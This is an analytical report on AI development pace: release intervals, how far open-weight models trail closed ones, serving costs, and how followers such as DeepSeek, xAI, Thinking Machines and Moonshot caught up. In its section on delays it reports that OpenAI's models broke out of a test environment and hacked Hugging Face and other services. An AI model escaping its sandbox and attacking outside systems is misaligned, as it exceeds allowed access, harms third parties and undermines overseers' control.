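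| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 (restricted) | 11 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | 10 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 |

The average interval fell only from 13 months to a little under 12, and even that change depends on which models count as major. If OpenAI's series started with GPT-4, in March 2023, its first interval would be 29 months and its releases would appear to speed up dramatically.

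Smaller updates arrive much more often. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 after four months and GPT-5.3-Codex two months after that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February. Frequent releases may divide the same progress into smaller steps. If a company's models gain 12 ECI points a year, it can release one model 12 points better than the last or four models, each three points better than the one before. Four releases give users some of the gains sooner, but the research is no faster.

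The interval between releases can be shorter than the time each model takes to build. Suppose four teams at a company each need 12 months to take a model from first experiments to release, and they start three months apart. The company then releases a model every three months, although the ideas in each one took a year to reach users. Hiring a fifth team would make releases more frequent, but each model would still take a year.

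### From release to dependable use

People can try a new model on the day of its release, but they may need months to learn what they can trust it with. Even OpenAI's own researchers, who have early access and don't need purchasing approval, took time to change how they worked. OpenAI reported that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 but had built them into daily work by mid-August. By then, the top tenth by usage were each using more than $7,000 worth of AI a day at public prices. Better models probably caused much of this growth, so it is an imprecise measure of how long people take to adapt.

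Six months after opening an account, individual users sent about 50% more messages or other requests a day than in their first month and tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI figures in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. This is consistent with people slowly finding uses for the product. But the product also improved during those six months, and if the analysis left out people who stopped using it, the average would have risen without anyone changing their habits.

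Dependable use also requires enough chips to answer everyone at an affordable price. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves its products, which cut the total cost of serving them by 20%. The same budget then pays for 25% more answers (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). Other software changes made text generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are independent, a fixed budget now pays for about 1.4 times as many answers as before.

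OpenAI's agents had their lowest success rate at this step when working alone, so the saving shows that AI can contribute to a task it can't yet handle by itself. A developer short of chips could use the saving to offer a model to more people sooner. A bank waiting for its lawyers to approve a model would save money but wouldn't deploy the model any sooner.

Software changes can improve chips that are already in place. New hardware may bring larger savings, but more slowly. In OpenAI's tests, its first custom chip, Jalapeño, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much text per watt as the commercial systems it was compared with, and responded 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. The company planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026.

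### What lengthens the path

Some delays are deliberate. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold a month after the incident, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

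Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the pause delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI shut down the system that ran its training environments on 20 July, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the chip time for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. Some of that work would have been necessary before release anyway. OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra by 9 September, only about seven weeks after the shutdown.

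Permanent requirements may add more time than a single pause because they apply to every later model. OpenAI now demands stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, whereas it previously left more of this work to the end. It also expanded the coverage of its monitoring systems during the pause, which adds work, and it warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Catching problems during training could still save time, since a fault found just before release may require staff to repeat weeks of work.

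Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers across the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" in an essay on 12 September 2026, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express.

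The dates so far show little sign of a slowdown. Anthropic finished Model 4 around the time of the essay or in the following weeks, and released Fable 5.2 less than two months after the essay. Models already in training can explain part of this, so dates from 2027 will be a better test of whether developers were serious about slowing down.

Outside evaluation could add time too. Sam McCandlish wrote in the statement that ETV Bharat published that Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company as part of its own effort to pace development.

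How much an outside evaluation delays a release depends on when it happens. Suppose a company needs eight weeks for its own safety tests and an outside evaluator needs six. If they work at the same time, the evaluation adds no delay. If the evaluator can begin only after the company has finished, the release comes six weeks later. A newcomer without safety specialists could find either arrangement harder than a leading company would.

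### When ideas arrive faster than tests

AI tools can create a delay by producing more ideas than people can test. If the tools speed up the early stages of research more than the later ones, untested ideas pile up.

A simple rule for queues shows what this can do to the lag:

average wait = ideas in the backlog / ideas tested per month

A laboratory with 40 untested ideas that tests ten a month has an average wait of four months. If AI lets it test 15 a month but also produces enough ideas to increase the backlog to 120, the average wait doubles to eight months, even though the laboratory is testing 50% more ideas each month.

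The best ideas may avoid a long wait for testing if researchers can recognise them early and prioritise them. Choosing which experiments to run therefore matters more as ideas become easier to generate, and AI's ability to do this is still uneven.

OpenAI expects its own bottlenecks to shift similarly. It thinks the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and that compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. A laboratory with fewer chips would probably reach that limit sooner.

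### How much credit AI tools deserve

Coding agents contributed little to Muon's nine-month path. It ended in July 2025, and METR's trial of experienced developers in the first half of that year found that AI slowed them down. The speedrun contest is a better explanation. Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon with Jeremy Bernstein, distrusted papers about new optimisers. He trusted only speedruns, where anyone could try to beat a method and show that it was a false improvement. Moonshot therefore had unusually good evidence that Muon was worth an expensive test.

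Its staff also included Jianlin Su, who had earlier proposed rotary embeddings and was one of the researchers who scaled up Muon. A newcomer with the same chips and public code might have taken much longer to work out why the weights were growing.

Today's agents could probably shorten this kind of work. Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing for AI research, ran agents on the speedrun and published about 10,000 logs of their experiments. The agents were very good at comparing optimisers, searching for the best settings and combining existing methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving. One agent could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Fitting a known method to a larger network is much like the work these agents did well, though the experiments would still take just as long to run on the chips.

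The effects of AI tools on the wait before release are much harder to separate from those of competition. A company that expects a rival to release a better model has a reason to finish its tests quickly, release an earlier version or divide its progress into more updates. Rivals were copying OpenAI's o1 within months, before agents could do much research. A company can also shorten its tests by hiring more people to run them. Any of these changes would produce the same release dates as faster testing with AI.

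METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but this estimate concerns how quickly scores rise, so it doesn't show whether research reaches users sooner. Agents could double the number of improvements in each model without changing the wait before release.

The clearest example of a company crediting an AI model is in serving software, where OpenAI reported a 20% saving and said GPT-5.6 Sol helped achieve it. Google reported similar gains from AlphaEvolve. But OpenAI did not say how much of the saving its engineers would have achieved without the model, or how much sooner any user got access as a result.

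As with a single research project, speeding up one stage of the path to users leaves the time spent on the other stages unchanged. Suppose a method takes nine months to reach a large model, the model is released three months after it is finished, and a hospital needs another 12 months before it relies on the product. If AI tools halve the first nine months, the total falls by 19%, from 24 months to 19.5. Halving the hospital's 12 months would save more, but that depends on how quickly the hospital can train staff, check results on its own patients and agree who is responsible for mistakes.

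## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A few months after a company releases a leading closed model, another developer usually publishes the weights of a model that scores about as well. Newcomers can then download a model they could not have built. How close this brings them to the frontier depends on how long ago closed models reached the same capability and what newcomers can do with the weights.

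### The measurements

Epoch AI calculated the lag in October 2025 from scores on its capability index, the ECI, and repeated the calculation for newer models in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which scores models from different years on one scale. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

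Other estimates cover narrower skills or more tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives hacking results for short tasks and for attacks on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a lag calculated from a cyber version of the ECI. A forum study combined 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, whose questions the testers keep secret.

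| Measured by | Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Trends in METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
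| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, Amazon Ergo (best American one) | 177 days |
| Forum study | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Forum study | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Some of the spread comes from the skills tested, because a model's lag can differ from one skill to another. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It was four months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag varied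 more. It was 2.2 months behind on the index and five on the short tasks, and on the network it did worse than a closed model seven months older.

Open-weight models may therefore trail further on long jobs than on short ones. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep to a long plan. Two other narrow tests gave lags in the same range. A study of cyber time horizons, summarised on 4o4-ai, estimated a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5, and Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

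Epoch AI reports a longer lag for Chinese models, which since 2023 have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. This figure doesn't measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because it includes closed Chinese models and leaves out American open-weight ones, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which were sometimes the best open-weight models available.

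### Two lags from the same scores

Even with identical scores, the lag depends on where the count starts. In Epoch AI's data, three models have these release dates and ECI scores:

| Model | Access | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

A forward-looking lag starts from a closed model and runs until an open-weight model matches it. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score 256 days after GPT-5 came out, or more than eight months. (Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had come within 0.06 points of it 13 days earlier.)

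The backward-looking lag is the time between the open-weight model and the first closed model that was at least as good. GPT-5 scored below the open-weight model's 151.60, and Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach that score, so the lag is 153 days, or five months.

Both counts are correct. They differ because closed models went from 150.00 to 153.45 with no public release in between, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60. If closed developers progressed steadily in private between those two releases, they passed 151.60 in late September 2025, which would make the lag about 208 days.

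The backward-looking count is more common because it needs only models that already exist. The forward-looking count comes closer to measuring how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, which is what a planner wants to know, but nobody can complete it until an open-weight model catches up.

Epoch AI looks backward but is lenient about ties. It resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates every score, and treats an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a reasonable way to handle noisy scores, but it shortens the measured lag. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

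The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, Raschka put the lag between the same two models at 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, which includes this growth, while measuring only on release days excludes it. For example, if a new open-weight model arrives every 90 days and is always 60 days behind on arrival, the lag is 60 days on release days but averages 105 days over all days.

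### Tests that flatter open-weight models

A model can score higher on a public benchmark if its developer leaves the benchmark's questions in the training data or builds practice environments that closely resemble its tasks. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more than closed ones. The forum study supports that suspicion, since it found that open-weight models' lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

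Part of that difference may come from how testers run the models. To keep private questions secret, they often run the models through other hosting companies instead of the Chinese developers' own services. Faults in the hosting companies' services can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Some of the private benchmarks were also not fully private, and the leaks would have favoured closed models.

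Rankings also vary by benchmark. The analyst firm RedMonk, cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 third on a well-known coding benchmark but tenth on an index of more practical work. RedMonk thinks it is more useful to ask when models become good enough for real jobs. It dates that point to November 2025 for closed models and between April and July 2026 for open-weight ones, which implies a lag of five to eight months.

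In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis write that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for real work.

### Tests that belong to one period

Cloutier and colleagues object to using one set of benchmarks for every year, because each benchmark suits only the models of its time. They split the record into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and give each its own tests. In each era, a leading lab pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up.

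The measured lag between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview depends on the test. On both the ECI and the Progress Index, R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests for the reasoning era, R1 was still 12.1 points short, and an updated version closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. Followers take longer to catch up on tests built around the newest skill than on a general index, which also counts skills that older models already had.

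In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era. The 4.8-month lag fits that pattern fairly well, at 56% of the previous era's 8.5 months, but the six-month lag is 71%. The pattern therefore depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the model that began the era. Three eras are also too few to support a forecast.

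### Models that closed developers hold back

These counts all start from a closed model's public release, so they leave out the months when only its developer can use it. Cloutier and colleagues guess that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Fable 5.

Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. If the mid-February guess is right, Amazon published Ergo's weights about 289 days after Anthropic finished a model of that standard. Amazon must have spent time testing Ergo too, so the lag between the two companies finishing their models would be shorter than 289 days. It would be 175 days only if both companies waited equally long before release.

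Some closed models never get a public score. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and it warns that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The estimates disagree about direction as well as size. AISI found a shorter lag on cyber skills in 2026 than in 2025. The forum study found that the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, but the gap in ECI points went only from about 7 to 8, and the newer figure has a confidence interval of 7 to 11. Raschka's lags on release days go up and down:

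| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind on that date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Extrapolating from such numbers is risky. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) projected that a shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index.

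Mozilla's trends also imply that open-weight models would overtake closed ones. In its fit, the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months, so open-weight models would catch up in roughly a year. But in November METR estimated that the time horizon of leading public models doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months would never catch up.

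Mozilla has also measured the gap in percentage points, which makes it look smaller. Closed models led by 8.04 points in January 2024, by almost nothing in February 2025 and by 3.3 points in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, announced that the gap had narrowed to "just 3%". Near the top of the scale, a gap of that size can still make a large difference in practice, since a model that gets 95% of questions right makes almost three times as many mistakes as one that gets 98.3% right.

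### A steady lag can hide a growing difference

Faster growth on both sides widens the gap in capability even if the lag in months stays the same. Rearranging the lag formula shows by how much:

R = g^lag

The table gives the leader's advantage, R, for a lag of four months (a third of a year) and three yearly growth rates, g. The last column uses Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of effective compute.

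| Yearly growth in effective compute | Leader's effective compute, as a multiple of the follower's | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.2 | 5 |
| 30-fold | 3.1 | 7 |
| 100-fold | 4.6 | 10 |

The same thing happens with time horizons. When they doubled every seven months, a model four months behind the leader could handle tasks about two thirds as long. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks less than half as long.

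Epoch AI's figures for 2026 contain a similar discrepancy. The average gap of 8 ECI points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Improving at that pace, an open-weight model 8 points behind would need eight and a half months to reach the closed model's current level, about twice the headline lag of four months.

A backward-looking lag also doesn't reflect the newest advance. Five days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on the Progress Index, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368. The release raised the score that Moonshot has to match, but the measured lag kept growing by one day per day, as it would have without Fable 5.2.

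GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on AISI's short cyber tasks, but in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its four-month figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

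### What the weights give a builder

An organisation that downloads the weights can skip pretraining, adapt the model to a task and keep its data in-house. No supplier can change or withdraw the model. The organisation can also study the model's internal workings, which a closed service doesn't allow.

Open-weight models can also be cheap to use for research. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated from advertised prices that the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A small team could make more than twice as many attempts for the same money.

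But the builder's own work adds to the lag. Suppose a startup downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot published it, when it was 64 days behind, and then spent 90 days on post-training. If this improved the model at the startup's own tasks but not in general, the product would be 154 days behind when it came out. To keep the lag at 64 days, the startup would have to add as much general capability in those 90 days as the leading laboratories had added in an earlier 90-day period.

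### The chips needed to run a large model

Someone who has a model's weights may also be unable to run it. The files Moonshot published for Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The model's 2.8 trillion parameters, at four bits each, account for 1.4 terabytes of that. Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its network for each token, which reduces computation. But the whole network has to stay loaded in memory because the next token may need a different part.

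vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a free program for serving models, gives the minimum hardware. The model barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and on the older B200 it needs at least 16. These are minimums for getting it to run. For real traffic, the serving guide in vLLM's *Kimi K3* calls for several servers, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

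Users can rent the hardware instead of buying it. The day after the weights came out, Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100s, a chip that vLLM doesn't list as suitable, and had it answering questions 11 minutes after starting the software. This cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. That is far less than training a frontier model costs, but too much for many universities and small companies. Retraining the whole model takes more memory than running it, because the training software must also store a correction for every weight.

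Smaller open-weight models need less hardware but trail closed models by more. In Mozilla's September figures, the best model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 40. Tom's Hardware notes that these are 10 and 23 points below the top score, so the four-month lag applies only to people who use a large model through someone else's servers. Mozilla describes Kimi K3 as open but says most people who have it can't afford to run it.

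In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A team with only one such card is therefore probably closer to a year behind than to four months.

### What open releases leave out

A model's weights are the result of training and don't include instructions for repeating it. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which defines open-source software, requires for an AI system to count as open source. Moonshot released more than most developers with Kimi K3. It published code and some of its training software, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

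A newcomer that downloads a model's weights without the data and the recipe gets the model's capabilities but much less of the know-how behind them. It can improve that model but can't easily build the next one, because it doesn't know which data sources the developer used, in what proportions, or which experiments failed. If the model has a weakness that comes from its pretraining data, the newcomer can try to correct it in post-training, but it can't change the data and train again.

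Licences can restrict what builders do with open-weight models. RedMonk found that Moonshot's licence terms became stricter between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Alibaba lets anyone use a small version of its Qwen 3.8-Max freely but limits commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion parameters.

The supply of new weights is also uncertain. @IT reports that RedMonk found developers now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that their reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business. Meta, which published the weights of Llama 3.1, has kept its newer model Muse Spark closed. Organisations that had planned to build on Meta's next open-weight model had to find another supplier or pay for a closed service.

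## Followers that came close to the frontier

Some developers of the open-weight models that newcomers download started far behind the leaders. The histories of four followers show which barriers a newcomer can get around and which it has to pay to overcome.

| Developer | Founded | Model | Months from founding to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | July 2023 | V3, December 2024 | 17 |
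| xAI (United States) | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 |
| Thinking Machines (United States) | February 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | 17 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | March 2023 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 40 |

### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already owned about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. When DeepSeek published V3, it also gave a training cost that soon became famous. It had used 2.788 million hours of chip time, which it priced at $2 an hour:

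2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

On the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used, this comes to about eight weeks of training.

DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3 is the rental price of one successful run. DeepSeek noted in its technical report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes wages and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3's base model into R1. If the final run took a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, the share that one estimate gives for OpenAI in 2024, the total compute would have cost about $56 million. Buying the chips for the final run instead of renting them would have cost about $61 million, assuming $30,000 each. A newcomer could have trained the model with $6 million of rented compute only if it already knew exactly what to do.

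DeepSeek's V3 came very close to the best closed models on the tests of its time. Cloutier and colleagues gave it a combined score of 94.1 on their benchmarks for the early scaling era, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. But they point out that OpenAI had built GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. DeepSeek was catching up with models that had barely improved while OpenAI put its effort into reasoning models.

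DeepSeek matched o1-preview on general indexes within 130 days. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. DeepSeek later fell further behind. In April 2026, the US testing centre CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

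### xAI and the purchase of chips

xAI had far more money. Its founder, Elon Musk, recruited researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading groups, and the company raised $12 billion in 2024. It had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running in Memphis 122 days after work on the site began, and it doubled that number in another 92 days. The first 100,000 were almost 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Grok 3, which xAI trained there, topped the LM Arena ranking when it came out.

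xAI therefore got to the frontier in less than two years by buying chips and hiring people who already had the know-how. It did not get as much from those chips as it might have. Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size, and uses them as examples of why the model with the most training compute isn't always the best.

By July 2026, xAI had become SpaceXAI, and its best model was Grok 4.5. In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, ranked it fourth, behind the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. He placed it ahead of the best from Meta and Google DeepMind, both backed by enormous cash flows. Money had put xAI among the leaders, but Moonshot had passed it with far less.

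### Thinking Machines and what a newcomer can get for free

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines. The company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had a product, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Its investors included Nvidia, and it reportedly signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Google's cloud business.

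Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, but it drew on other developers' work. According to its release notes, much of the design follows DeepSeek-V3. Both models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialised parts. The company used Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun, for the largest weight matrices. It began post-training with examples written by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

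These examples started post-training but accounted for only a small fraction of its compute. Most went to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. A newcomer could therefore borrow a design, an optimiser and initial training examples, but it still had to pay for the two stages that use the most chips.

Inkling came out one day before Kimi K3, which makes the two easy to compare. These scores come from the companies' own release notes, which also include results from outside testers:

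| Test | Inkling | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 87.2% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 94.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: tasks on a computer's command line | 63.8% | 88.3% | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| GDPval-AA v2: professional work, Elo rating | 1238 | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |

Elo ratings can be turned into expected results in head-to-head comparisons. If one model is rated d points below another, its expected share of wins is

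1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Kimi K3 is 92 points below Claude Fable 5, so it should win about 37% of comparisons with it. Inkling is 522 points below and should win about 5%. Inkling looks close to the frontier on science questions but is far from it on longer practical work.

Thinking Machines acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available and presented it as a good base for customers to adapt. The model card, *Inkling-NVFP4*, describes Inkling as materially below frontier capabilities in tests related to loss of control.

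Thinking Machines also learned quickly from its first attempt. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, matched or beat Inkling on many benchmarks while using 12 billion parameters for each token instead of 41 billion. The company attributes this to improvements in the pretraining data and recipe. It had hired experienced people and could read DeepSeek's published methods, yet its second recipe was considerably better than its first, which suggests that some know-how comes only from training a large model.

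### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than Inkling, but Moonshot had been building models for much longer. Lambert says Moonshot has far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Its researchers were shocked when he joked on a visit that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100s to use. He thinks Chinese companies have devoted a larger share of their chips to training because they had fewer users to serve. That advantage may not last, since demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions.

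The US government disputes that Moonshot had so few chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused the company of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). The Insider identifies the chips as GB300s, the type Thinking Machines used for Inkling. If the accusation is true, K3 is weaker evidence that clever methods can make up for a lack of good hardware.

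Moonshot built on DeepSeek's published work. *Kimi K2* describes a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces several parts of K3 to DeepSeek, including its way of compressing attention. Attention is the part of a network that relates each token to earlier ones. Its standard form compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work.

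Moonshot replaced three quarters of K3's attention layers with its own method, Kimi Delta Attention. Each of these layers keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text, so doubling the text only doubles the computation. The summary loses some detail, so every fourth layer still uses standard attention. Lambert traces the idea to Gated Delta Networks, which came out in late 2024 and owed much to academic research. The idea reached a model as large as K3 in less than two years.

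In *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), Moonshot reports that changes to design, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The company still ranks K3 below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and admits to "a noticeable gap in user experience".

Kimi K3 was near the frontier on many tests of coding and office work, but it was much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven.

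### Can followers invent faster?

According to Epoch AI, a developer with little compute can invent better methods, copy them, or learn from stronger models. Each of these routes closes the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

Followers may be more inventive because a shortage of chips forces them to look for savings, and a failed experiment with a new design wastes less compute when the training run is small. A leader about to start a run many times larger has more reason to stick with methods it trusts. DeepSeek, a company short of compute, invented both a compressed form of attention and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

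Leaders can test more ideas than followers, and at larger scale. They can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Those ideas might not have needed huge amounts of compute, so the leaders' success may owe more to their staff. Either way, their record gives no reason to expect followers to invent faster.

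Moonshot's own figure, an efficiency gain of 2.5 times in a year, supports the same conclusion. It is slightly below the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the field, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Progress at about the normal rate would keep a follower from falling further behind on methods but would not close a gap in chips. Moonshot and DeepSeek also publish many of their inventions, so leaders can use them too.

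### How quickly methods spread

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a good example of how much a follower can reconstruct from limited information. DeepMind presented its results in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until July 2021. A small academic team knew the broad outline of the design, but not the exact network or the training techniques. Within seven months it had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and it published its paper the same day as DeepMind's.

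Epoch AI compares RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 on how closely their predicted protein shapes match the real ones. RoseTTAFold, the academics' system, scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, so RoseTTAFold fell short of a perfect score by twice as much. It probably used about half as much training compute. The academics achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but the details they lacked still made a considerable difference.

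Several developers reproduced o1's main advance within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic did so within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, one of the fastest to reproduce it was another leading company.

Knowing that an idea works saves a follower much of the search. Suppose only one of ten plausible ideas works, and each costs $10 million to test. A developer that tests them in random order will spend an average of $55 million to find the one that works. A follower that already knows which one it is can spend $10 million. Even a short announcement can therefore help competitors choose which idea to pursue.

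Followers still have to run many experiments of their own. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI. If they could copy the leaders' training methods, they wouldn't need most of the compute they use for experiments.

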